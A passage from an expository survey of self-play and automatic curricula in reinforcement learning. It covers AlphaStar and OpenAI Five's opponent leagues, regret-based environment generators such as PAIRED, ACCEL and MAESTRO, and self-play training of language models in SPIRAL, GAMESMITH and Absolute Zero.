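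This is good evidence of lasting progress but weaker evidence of novelty, because the test strategies came from people and the agents lost reward for departing from human play. In the ladder games, people also could not practise against an agent they could identify. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

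### OpenAI Five's simpler supply of opponents

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy the main building in each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each of OpenAI Five's heroes takes about 20,000 actions in that time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how five copies of one network controlled the team. The network learned through PPO, like the hide-and-seek agents, and did not imitate human games.

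In 80% of training games, the latest version played itself. In the other 20%, it played an older version, which the system chose using a score q. The chance of choosing a version is proportional to e^q, and a new version starts with the highest score in the pool. Whenever the current agent beats version i, the system lowers that version's score:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (Npᵢ)

Here N is the number of past versions and pᵢ is the chance of choosing version i. Dividing by pᵢ means that a version doesn't lose points faster just because the agent plays it more often. If the agent wins a share w of its games against a version, that version's score falls by an average of 0.01w/N for each game against the pool. If a fixed pool of 100 versions starts with equal scores, then after 25,000 games a version the agent beats 90% of the time would be chosen 37% as often as one it beats half the time.

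Like AlphaStar's rule, this one favours opponents that the current agent still struggles to beat. But all the opponents were earlier versions of OpenAI Five, and none had trained specifically to exploit it.

### Rewards and random conditions

A hero earned 5 points for winning and lost 1 for dying. Berner and colleagues also rewarded events that players generally consider good, such as gaining gold or damaging enemy buildings. They subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that rewarding one team penalized the other.

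Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so late events would have brought far more reward than early ones. To balance this, the program multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. An event after half an hour therefore counted for about 22% as much as the same event at the start. Another setting, "team spirit", controlled how much heroes shared their rewards:

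r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

A hero's own reward is ρ, and the team's average reward is ρ̄. During training, τ started at 0.3, which made it clearer whose actions had earned the reward, and later rose to 1, where all five heroes shared rewards equally.

In a small test, agents whose only reward signal was winning or losing still learned to beat a simple scripted bot consistently, but they learned much more slowly and played less well early in the game. On the researchers' skill scale, the scripted bot scored about 105, these agents reached 155, and the version that beat the world champions scored 254. Agents could therefore learn to play without the extra rewards, but nobody showed that they could have beaten professionals without them.

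The researchers also varied the heroes in training games, along with their starting strength and the items they bought. Roshan, a powerful creature that guards a fixed place on the map, killed early agents so reliably that they would have learned to avoid it. The researchers randomised its health so that agents sometimes met a Roshan weak enough to kill, which improving opponents alone would not have achieved.

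The agents tended to move as a group of five along one route, which won fights but gave up resources elsewhere. The researchers also assigned heroes to particular routes and penalised them for leaving, but this may have been unnecessary, since it made little difference in a later comparison.

### Ten months without starting again

OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019, while its designers kept changing the game, the network and its inputs. They made more than 20 major changes using a method they called surgery. When they added neurons or inputs, for example, they usually set the new connections so that the larger network initially behaved like the old one. They roughly estimated that restarting training after each change would have taken about 40 months instead of ten.

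Berner and colleagues then trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing used for the original agent, and Rerun won more than 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun was still improving when they stopped training it, whereas the original agent had levelled off at a lower skill in the same game. The original's long history of changes had probably held it back.

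The order of the changes could help as well. One powerful item, the Divine Rapier, falls to the ground when its owner dies, and an enemy can pick it up. When OpenAI tried training with every item from the start, agents that used the Rapier got worse. The original training had added it only after the heroes shared all their rewards. This order may have worked as a curriculum, although OpenAI's engineers had not planned it as one.

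### Champions, and four days of public games

OpenAI Five lost both its games against professional teams at a major tournament in August 2018. In its report on the event, OpenAI said the system needed more training, bug fixes and fewer scripted parts. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games of about 38 and 21 minutes.

OpenAI then let anyone play against the system from 18 to 21 April to find out whether OpenAI Five was vulnerable to clever strategies, as its earlier one-against-one bot had been. According to Berner and colleagues, the system won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without them, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

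Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. GamesBeat reports that the first human victory came after 459 games, and ONE Esports identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. One team won ten of the 42 games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports attributes that team's ten-game streak to "split-pushing", in which players attack different parts of the map instead of gathering for one large fight.

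OpenAI Five hardly ever lost, so a run of ten wins against it with one strategy is unlikely to be luck. It probably had a weakness that skilled players could exploit repeatedly. Most of the public evidently couldn't find or carry out such a strategy in four days. A trained attacker could have searched for much longer, as the KataGo attackers did.

### Why OpenAI Five managed without exploiters

Both projects relied on a good deal of work by hand, but in different places.

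| | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 971,000 to imitate, plus build orders to follow | None to imitate |
| Opponents | League with two kinds of exploiter | Latest version and older ones |
| Extra rewards | Following human build orders | Gold, experience, damage to buildings and others |
| Other sources of variety | Three races | Random heroes, items and starting strength |
| Decisions made by scripts | None of the main ones | Buying items, upgrading abilities, moving the courier |
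| Limits on the game | Four maps in the ladder games | 17 of 117 heroes, a few items left out |

The scripts probably explain part of the difference. Much of the cycling in StarCraft comes from deciding what to build, which AlphaStar had to do itself. The nearest equivalents for OpenAI Five were choosing heroes and buying items. During training, heroes were chosen at random and a partly random script bought the items, so the network had fewer ways to settle into a narrow strategy that another strategy would beat.

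Choosing heroes at random also served part of an exploiter's purpose. Seventeen heroes allow about 4.9 million pairings of two teams, so the agent could face an unfamiliar problem even when playing an exact copy of itself. AlphaStar's main agents got more of their variety from opponents with unusual strategies.

A smaller experiment fits this explanation. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) trained agents on a card game in which the deal changes each time. Agents trained against their latest version won 43.5% of games against the strongest test opponent, compared with 40.6% for agents trained against older versions. The training was short, however, and older versions might have helped more in a longer run.

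The closest test comes from AlphaStar's shorter runs, where main agents that trained only against current and past versions of themselves, much as OpenAI Five did, rated 284 points lower than those that also trained against exploiters. Berner and colleagues report no test of adding exploiters to OpenAI Five, so we can only guess why it managed without them. Although it beat the best human team, OpenAI Five might still have benefited from exploiters, because training in a league might have exposed the split-pushing problem before the public found it.

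### Cheaper leagues and their successors

AlphaStar's league was too expensive for most researchers to copy. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried a smaller version that processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. Within days, its main agent settled on one of two early attacks. With so little training, exploiters that were reset to the imitation network could no longer catch up with the main agent.

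Han and colleagues used human knowledge to make up for some of the missing computation. They started six exploiters from human games that featured particular units or tactics, and let exploiters continue from earlier ones that could still win 20–50% of games against the main agent. They also wrote rules for a few decisions, such as which building to construct after seeing enemy aircraft. After 57 days of training, the project's agents had won 35 of 36 games against four Master and Grandmaster players, although they could play only Zerg on one map.

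In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang et al. (2023) gave exploiters specific goals, which made them better at finding weaknesses, and trained agents to model their opponents during play. They report training a superhuman agent with orders of magnitude fewer resources than AlphaStar used.

Many recent leagues are much simpler. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) keeps one strong existing agent and at most eight past versions of the learner, and usually discards the version that the learner beats most often. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a poker system, adds hand-made weak players so that its agent also learns to take advantage of common mistakes. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses AlphaStar's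 prioritised choice of opponents but not its exploiters.

Drone racing gives a clearer test of what varied opponents add. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained some drones only against their own past versions, and others also against a fixed set of drones that had trained alone or in separate groups. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, the drones trained against more varied opponents completed more of the course and flew slightly faster, averaging 4.96 seconds per lap compared with 5.06.

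Drones that had trained alone won the most races but also crashed the most, so training against varied opponents improved safety more than the chance of winning. In five real one-on-one races, the league-trained drone finished every time, while a five-time Swiss champion completed 53% of the course on average. When eight copies of the league-trained drone raced in simulation, average completion fell to 56%.

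Training against exploiters can help in other settings too. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studied groups that have to stop one member from taking more than its share. On a scale where 6 means no protection, groups trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored 1.20 to 1.51, compared with 1.90 to 2.24 for groups trained against one fixed opponent. But these scores understate how well a cheat could do by always demanding the resource.

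Leagues have not made agents safe from new exploiters. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared league training, PSRO and other methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. League training and PSRO made agents harder to exploit than an agent trained in the single-player game, but a new exploiter still learned to win more than half its games against every agent. In competitive Pokémon, *VGC-Bench* (2025) grouped its agents by how many teams they had trained with, and trained an exploiter against the highest-rated agent in each of the four groups. All four exploiters won about 100% of their games. One of its agents had also won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, so here too, being able to beat experts did not guarantee that an agent could withstand an exploiter.

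### Was competition enough?

AlphaStar is evidence against the strong claim that competition alone is enough. Without human games, its agents did worse than a bot meant for beginners, and even after imitation they improved little until training also encouraged them to keep playing like people. OpenAI Five is better evidence for the claim, since it learned to beat professionals without copying them. But its designers rewarded useful steps toward winning, scripted some difficult decisions and weakened the monster Roshan so that agents would learn to fight it.

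The exploiters are harder to classify. DeepMind decided whom they would play and when to reset them, as a teacher would, but did not tell them which weaknesses to look for. The main agents also had to find their own replies. The league therefore still produced an autocurriculum, within a structure designed by people to keep the agents from cycling through the same strategies.

Both projects are compatible with Leibo and colleagues' more cautious hypothesis that competition works under certain conditions. But that hypothesis is less ambitious if the conditions include a library of human games or a reward for every tower. With competition, much of the slow work of designing problems for agents moved into designing the opponents, rewards and starting conditions.

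## Learned generators of training environments, from 2017

An environment generator, a learning system that produces the levels or tasks on which another agent trains, can take over part of this design work. It is still a kind of opponent, but it competes only by building the game.

### Alice sets a task and Bob repeats it

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues trained two policies, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling the same body. Alice acts for a while and then stops. In one version, the program resets the environment and Bob has to reach the state where Alice stopped. In the other, Bob starts from that state and has to undo what Alice did. Because Alice sets a task by carrying it out, nobody has to write a list of tasks, and any task Bob has to repeat is known to be possible.

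The rewards depend on how long each policy takes:

Alice's reward = c × max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob's reward = −c × t_B

Here t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take, and c is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, t_B is set to the number of steps that Alice left unused. For example, if they share 80 steps and Bob fails at a task that took Alice 5, t_B is 75 and Alice earns 70c. If the task took her 30 steps, t_B is 50 and she earns 20c. Alice therefore does best by setting the quickest task that Bob can't do, which is probably just beyond his current ability.

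In a grid world with a light switch, a key switch and a door, Alice at first touched nothing, then set tasks with one object, and later with two or three. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced Alice with a random policy, that policy never used more than one object.

The games with Alice were meant to prepare Bob for other tasks. In a corridor with 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but then held Bob back, because random steps rarely lead far. Training with a learned Alice worked about as well as a reward for visiting unfamiliar positions. In a simplified StarCraft task without enemies, Bob learned to produce soldiers faster than an agent with a novelty reward and ended up producing more. These comparisons count only Bob's practice on the final task, not the games with Alice, so they overstate the reduction in training.

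In a small, predictable world that the program can reset, Alice and Bob can be in equilibrium only if Bob knows the fastest route between every pair of states. If Bob were slow on some route, Alice could earn reward by setting it as a task, and Bob could then improve. This argument assumes that Alice can switch to any task immediately, but policy gradient training changes behaviour in small steps, so Alice can get stuck on one kind of task. In a simulated swimming task, Alice mostly taught Bob to swim in one direction.

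OpenAI applied asymmetric self-play to robotic manipulation in 2021. *AutoDIME* lists this work among several projects in which one agent sets goals and a second tries to reach them, with the aim of making the second better at a range of tasks.

### Why making a level hard is not enough

Alice works inside an existing environment, whereas POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, 2019) generated new terrain for a simulated walker. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes POET as a population of terrain generators and walkers that periodically swap partners. The generators' objective is to lower the walkers' scores, which doesn't require the terrain to be passable. So POET tests many new environments and discards those where scores fall outside a range its designers chose by hand. Dennis and colleagues object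 that this wastes a lot of computation.

Their own method, PAIRED, needs no such range. It trains three networks: a generator that builds levels, a "protagonist" that the researchers want to train, and an "antagonist" that plays the same levels. The generator's reward is

regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

Strictly, regret is the gap between the best return attainable in a level and the agent's own return. PAIRED uses the antagonist's return to estimate the best one.

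In the maze experiments, an agent that reached the goal after M of T steps scored 1 − 0.9M/T, and one that never reached it scored 0. Suppose T is 250 and the generator can choose among three levels:

| Level | Protagonist | Antagonist | Protagonist's score | Antagonist's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | Reaches goal in 25 steps | Reaches goal in 25 steps | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
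| Short maze | Fails | Reaches goal in 50 steps | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Goal walled off | Fails | Fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The short maze and the impossible level are equally good for a generator that only minimises the protagonist's score, since the protagonist scores 0 in both. Once the protagonist sometimes solves the maze, the impossible level gives the lower score, but the protagonist learns nothing from it. A generator that maximises regret chooses the short maze.

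The regret reward also favours easier levels among those the protagonist can't solve. If the antagonist needed 125 steps to solve a longer maze, it would score 0.55, so the generator would earn less from that maze than from the short one. Once the protagonist can solve the short maze as quickly as the antagonist, the regret falls to zero and the generator has to produce a harder one.

### What the guarantee promises

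Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED produces a minimax-regret policy under certain conditions. In symbols, with π for the protagonist's policy and θ for a level, this is a policy that achieves

min_π max_θ Regret(π, θ)

The protagonist's largest regret on any level is as small as possible. The proof requires that the three networks are in a Nash equilibrium and that the generator and antagonist could not do better by changing their strategies together. These two then act like one player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist.

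Minimax regret can favor a different policy than preparing for the lowest score does. Suppose policy A scores 0 on both of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. A has the better worst score, but its largest regret is 100, compared with 1 for B. Minimax regret therefore favors B, as most people would.

Dennis and colleagues also prove that a minimax-regret policy succeeds on every solvable level if two conditions hold. At least one policy must succeed on all solvable levels, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the differences among successes or among failures.

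Neither result shows that training will reach an equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that multi-agent training may not converge. If the generator and antagonist could still gain by changing their strategies together, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. This guarantee means little if the antagonist is weak. An equilibrium would also end the curriculum, because the generator could no longer find a level on which the antagonist did better.

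### Results in mazes

The generator placed an agent, a goal and up to 50 blocks in a grid with 169 free squares. Agents saw only a 5×5 patch. During training, the routes to the goal became longer, and the protagonist learned to solve longer mazes than agents trained on random levels or against a generator that minimised their score.

Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on levels that people had designed. They ran training five times for each method, and the agents from each run attempted each level ten times.

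| Training levels | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Score-minimising generator | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED clearly outperformed training on random levels, which almost never contain long corridors, but its agents failed most attempts at both layouts. The researchers had chosen the training settings partly by testing agents on a different maze and labyrinth, so these kinds of layout were not entirely new to the project.

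To approximate POET, Dennis and colleagues tested a version with populations of agents and score-minimising generators. Its agents were no better at solving long mazes than agents trained on random levels. The version lacked many of POET's parts, so this result is weak evidence against POET itself.

### Weak generators and misleading regret

PAIRED's performance depended on how the generator built its levels. In another design, the generator went through the grid square by square, placing the agent, the goal, a block or nothing in each. Protagonists trained this way solved mazes with routes of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the design that worked. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained generator made mostly impossible levels. Both agents would then have scored zero, leaving the generator no difference in reward to learn from.

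The antagonist can also give a poor estimate of the best possible score. If it stops improving, the generator gets no reward for harder levels that the antagonist can't solve. To avoid this, Dennis and colleagues tried keeping a small population of agents and using the current best as the antagonist. This did worse than keeping one antagonist, perhaps because the antagonist kept changing.

Training can stall even when regret is measured accurately. Suppose a level has two identical doors with the goal behind one of them, and an agent has time to try only one. The best policy for that layout scores 1, but an agent that can't tell the doors apart averages 0.5, so its regret stays at 0.5 however long it trains. A generator that maximises regret would choose this level over a maze with a regret of 0.3 that the agent could still learn to solve.

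The minimax-regret guarantee does not prevent this kind of stagnation. If the doors make a regret of 0.5 unavoidable, the agent can have a regret of 0.3 on every maze and still satisfy the guarantee. PAIRED's regret estimate has the same problem because it compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. With several attempts, the antagonist will probably guess the right door at least once, so the estimated regret is close to 0.5 even if the agents are equally good.

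### Keeping good levels and editing them

One response to weak generators is to create levels at random instead of training a generator. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) estimates the agent's regret on each random level and saves the levels with the highest estimates for further practice. This works only if random levels are sometimes useful.

ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also edits the saved levels. It makes small changes to a level that the agent has practised on and keeps the new version if its estimated regret is high enough. Over many edits, a useful level can grow into a more complex one that a random generator would hardly ever produce. Like POET, ACCEL builds new levels from old ones, but it trains one general agent instead of a population and needs only one desktop graphics processor.

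ACCEL has the same equilibrium guarantee as PAIRED. But saving and editing levels doesn't solve the problem of unavoidable regret, because a level with two identical doors could stay in the collection as long as its score remained high.

### Choosing the opponent and the level together

In a competitive game, the difficulty of a level depends on the opponent. An open arena may be dangerous against an opponent that attacks directly, while winding corridors may be harder against one that defends. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, illustrate the problem with a table of an agent's regret against three opponents on four levels:

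| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.350 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |

Level 3 has the highest average regret of any level, and opponent C has the highest of any opponent, so choosing the level and opponent separately pairs these two, with a regret of 0.4. The agent's largest regret is 0.6, against opponent A on level 1.

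MAESTRO keeps past versions of the agent as opponents and saves a separate collection of high-regret levels for each. It favours the opponent whose collection contains the level with the highest regret, but gives every opponent some chance of being chosen. Past versions make the regret estimates more reliable, because a frozen opponent doesn't change after the program has scored a level.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on a laser-tag game and a car-racing game. On human-designed levels, its agents did better against unfamiliar opponents than agents trained with other automatic curricula. In tests on four laser-tag levels and three Formula 1 tracks, they also beat specialists that had trained directly on the test levels. This is good evidence that varied practice can be more useful than repeated practice on the target level, at least in these two games. But MAESTRO works only for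 two-player zero-sum games.

### Helping agents reach the later stages of hide-and-seek

In the one-room hide-and-seek game, a team's reward is a poor measure of its learning. For the teacher that placed the boxes and ramp, *AutoDIME* therefore compared three rewards that don't depend on who wins:

- **Prediction error:** how far the critic's estimate of future reward is from the target it is learning to predict.
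- **Value disagreement:** how far apart two critics are after starting from different random weights.
- **Policy disagreement:** how far the agent's choices differ from those of a second network that is learning to copy them.

Each method had at least eight training runs. The room was larger than OpenAI's, which made it harder to discover useful actions by chance.

| How the program placed objects | Runs reaching ramp use | Runs reaching ramp defence |
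|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 25% |
| Teacher rewarded for policy disagreement | 60% | 36% |
| Teacher rewarded for value disagreement | 100% | 89% |
| Teacher rewarded for prediction error | 100% | 100% |

Choosing good starting positions therefore made the later stages much more reliable, although it added no strategy beyond the four already known. When the teacher also placed the hiders and seekers, the agents learned much less, perhaps because it concentrated on too few situations.

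The prediction-error teacher did best in hide-and-seek but failed in a test with one agent, a ramp and a box in a maze without doors. The agent had to use the ramp to climb over walls and reach the box. Of the randomly sampled levels, 86% were impossible, and only about 7% were both solvable and difficult. On these difficult levels, agents trained with the prediction-error teacher did worse than agents trained on random levels.

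The researchers then made the reward partly random. In half the episodes the agent got twice the usual reward near the box, and in the other half it got nothing. The prediction-error teacher now chose easy levels throughout training, because an agent that spent longer near the box produced more prediction errors that learning could not remove. Value disagreement avoided this problem, which resembles the one with the two identical doors, because two critics can agree on the average reward even when neither can predict the next one. Agents trained with a value-disagreement teacher learned to solve the difficult levels, while agents trained on random levels learned none of them.

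Chen and colleagues chose starting situations without a separate teacher. Their method gives each saved situation s a weight

w(s) = α × (recent change in its estimated value)² + (disagreement between the two sides' estimates)

The disagreement term is the variance of the two sides' estimates, with the sign of one reversed because the game is zero-sum. The constant α sets the weight given to recent change. In the ramp-use stage, the program often started the seeker near a wall, where the seeker was more likely to discover how to use the ramp.

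Starting 70% of games from saved situations and the rest from the usual random positions halved the experience agents needed to reach all four stages. If the underlying training method is guaranteed to find an equilibrium, this change preserves the guarantee as long as every normal starting position keeps appearing.

In a simulated football drill with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, the method also produced policies that were less exploitable than those from ordinary self-play, with an estimated exploitability of 0.45 compared with 0.83. However, the method requires restarting a game from any saved situation, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with physical robots.

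### Choosing tasks from video

An agent that loses every game may still be close to winning, but its win rate doesn't show this. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* describes a StarCraft team that outnumbered its enemies but then lost to the last one. A model that could interpret video recommended more practice on the same task, and the team's win rate rose from 0% to about 80%.

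The agents in this study cooperated against the game's built-in AI, so their opponents did not learn. Each curriculum contained 16 tasks. The researchers then gave the agents further training on three unfamiliar battles and measured their win rates, averaged over five runs:

| Curriculum | 10 marines against 11 | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
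| Chosen from video and text | 53% | 84% | 76% |
| Chosen from text only | 51% | 0% | 21% |
| Random | 49% | 0% | 59% |
| Chosen by estimated regret (two methods) | 0–4% | 0% | 0–3% |
| No earlier tasks | 40% | 4% | 16% |

Video helped a lot in the battle against four Zealots but gave no clear advantage in the battle between marines. The regret-based curricula did worse than no curriculum. This may be partly because agents got rewards for damaging enemies as well as for winning, so a high regret estimate didn't necessarily identify a task that would teach them to win.

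Careful tuning can also partly substitute for a curriculum. Agents trained separately on each battle, with settings chosen from about 1,700 combinations, beat the video-guided agents on two of the three maps. But that search used about 100 times as much experience per battle as the whole video-guided curriculum.

### Choosing traffic for self-play drivers

Regret estimates worked better in a study of driving. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to control all the vehicles in scenes from real traffic recordings. Their program chose which scenes the policy practised on but did not create new ones.

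They compared several ways of scoring a scene. The most reliable regret estimate was the highest return a vehicle had achieved in the scene minus the critic's current estimate. Another score was p(1 − p), where p is the share of vehicles that reach their destinations. This score is highest when half of them succeed, and such scenes are useful for the same reason that evenly matched opponents are useful in self-play.

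| Training scenes | Best result compared with random choice |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% success a billion steps earlier, in 77% less time |
| 10,000 | 99% success with over 55% less experience |
| 80,000 | 99% success with 72% less experience |

With 80,000 scenes, favouring heavy traffic worked as well as the learned curriculum. A vehicle counted as successful if it reached its destination, even if it crashed on the way. The drivers trained on random scenes scored higher on some measures of realistic driving, because the curriculum changed which scenes the agents practised but not what they were rewarded for.

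The scores differed in the kind of difficulty they selected. Regret estimates increasingly favoured crowded scenes, while p(1 − p) favoured scenes with few vehicles, because one failure changes the success rate more with fewer vehicles. One regret estimate counted every surprise as useful, including crashes, and barely improved on random choice.

Koprulu and colleagues also suggest that self-play keeps old scenes difficult. As some vehicles learn to drive better, they take different routes through a junction and can create new conflicts for the others. A scene can therefore become useful for training again even though its roads and starting positions haven't changed.

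## Self-play for language models, 2024–2026

The generators in the maze and driving experiments could vary only the parts of one game. A language model can write a new problem in words or code and then try to solve it, so one model can be both the generator and the learner. This kind of self-play changes the model's weights. In contrast, *AgentGarten*'s players only kept written notes, and the model that wrote the warriors in Digital Red Queen stayed the same.

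Language models learn much of their reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out its reasoning and gets a reward if its final answer is right. But people have to collect the problems, and the supply may run short as models improve. Self-play can get around this by having models play games against each other, where the rules determine who gets the reward, or by having a model set problems for itself.

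### Three small games

A 2024 system trained a model on one game, a word game. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used three: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation over resources, and Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with a three-card deck. One model plays both sides, with its current role given in the prompt. On each turn it writes out its reasoning and then a move. At the end of the game, the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw.

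The two sides often have unequal chances. The first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a win by the first player says less about the quality of the moves. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average for each role in each game, and compare every result with it:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

Here R is the result of the game, b is the role's average result, α sets how slowly the average changes, and A is the score that training uses. Suppose the first player averages +0.4 and the second −0.4. A win then scores 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, and a loss scores −1.4 and −0.6, respectively.

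Without these separate averages, the model stopped reasoning within 100 to 200 training steps. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average score on general reasoning tests fell to 40%. With the separate averages, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose to 47%.

The main experiments started from base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The table gives results on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning for Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion weights.

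| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitating 25,000 games by a larger model | 39.7% |
| Self-play on Kuhn poker | 43.4% |
| Self-play on all three games | 44.5% |

Training on Kuhn poker alone produced most of the gain. Models with more prior training improved much less. An instruction-tuned Llama model rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers rose from 60.4% to 61.8%.

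Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training against an opponent that made random moves caused the model to collapse. Models trained against Mistral Small 3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved at first but then levelled off, and they gained less on the reasoning tests than models trained by self-play.

The model that played against a fixed opponent, Gemini, raised its win rate from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. The self-play model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take the rising win rate as a sign that the first model was exploiting its opponent, and the stable one as a sign that self-play provided a steady challenge. But a model that was getting better at the games would also win more often against Gemini, and the agents in *Territory Paint Wars* kept a 50% win rate while they got much worse.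 The reasoning tests are better evidence that an improving opponent helped, because the opponent had no influence on the scoring.

### Why a game might help with mathematics

In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet can fold and lose one chip, or call and lose two. The model learned to write out both cases and compare them. It often used the same method in mathematics, for example by trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on in an equation.

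Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for such patterns in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which makes sense because few mathematics problems need them. During the same training, the model's average mathematics score rose from 31.2 to 39.6.

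These figures show that the model reasoned in similar ways in both settings, but not that it learned the methods from the games, since pretraining had already exposed it to a lot of mathematics. Playing games may have made the model use a familiar method more often.

The model may also have learned the more basic skill of giving a complete answer in the required form. Before training, it won only 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player choosing random legal moves won 24.5%. The untrained model also won only 0.2% of its games in a dice game that was not part of the training. An ordinary instruction-tuned model won 97.6% of the dice games, and so did a model trained only on noughts and crosses. It is hard to see what noughts and crosses could teach about dice, so the untrained model had probably been failing to make valid moves.

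This probably accounts for some, but not all, of the improvement on reasoning tests too. Imitating a larger model's games should also teach the required form, but it produced just over half the gain of self-play.

### Generating more games

If three games help, more might help further, so *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write them. One model writes the rules and another writes the code, inside a template whose scoring code it can't change. A third model, from a different family, then programs the same rules without seeing the first version. The system plays both versions from the same random starting points and rejects the game if their results ever differ. It also removes duplicate games.

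This produced 26 new games. Including variants of these and SPIRAL's three games, the collection had 336 versions, but 173 of them changed only how the game looked on the page.

Li and colleagues trained models on the collection in two stages. Each model first imitated a larger teacher, Qwen3-32B, that had played the games against itself, and then learned through self-play. The table shows the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 reasoning tests.

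| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Imitating the teacher's moves without its reasoning | 28.8% |
| Imitating the teacher on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% |
| Imitating the teacher on problems that are not games | 60.8% |
| Imitating the teacher on the generated games | 62.5% |
| The same, then self-play with SPIRAL's averages | 62.7% |
| The same, then self-play with a new baseline | 64.9% |

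Of the 19.4 points the student gained, 17.0 came from imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, not from competition. The stronger model did not learn during its games, and its moves were useless to the student without the reasoning. Ordinary reasoning problems worked nearly as well as games for this student and clearly better for Mistral-Nemo (53.7% compared with 47.9%).

The new baseline deals with a difficulty that comes with having many games. SPIRAL's running averages need many results from the same game, but a model that trains on hundreds of versions sees each one only a few times. Li and colleagues combine the few results available with a prediction from similar games:

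b = (nȳ + κm) / (n + κ)

Here ȳ is the average of n other results from the same game and role in the current batch, m is the prediction, and κ sets the prediction's weight. When n and κ are both 4, the average and the prediction count equally, so an average of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.1 give a baseline of 0.3.

The variety of games mattered more than the number of recordings. With the number of recordings fixed, increasing the number of game families (a game and its variants) from 4 to 23 raised the average score from 59.1% to 63.5%. With all 29 families, using more than about 1,000 recordings made little difference. This test used only imitation, so it doesn't show that self-play keeps improving with more games.

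*GAMESMITH* also offers a more specific explanation of the link with mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 6.1 points higher in mathematics after training on the generated games than after training on SPIRAL's three games, but slightly lower in logic and in keeping track of objects. Many of the new betting and negotiation games require arithmetic, such as adding up cards and finding a remainder, so the students read many worked calculations, although none came from a mathematics test. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by retraining without the arithmetic games.

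### A model that writes its own programming problems

In the second design, one role proposes problems and another solves them, as Alice and Bob did in asymmetric self-play. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model for both roles and a Python interpreter as the judge. A round of training goes like this:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier problems and writes a different program, together with an input.
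2. Python runs the program. The system discards it if it causes an error, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The system hides one part of the problem, and the solver tries several times to work it out.
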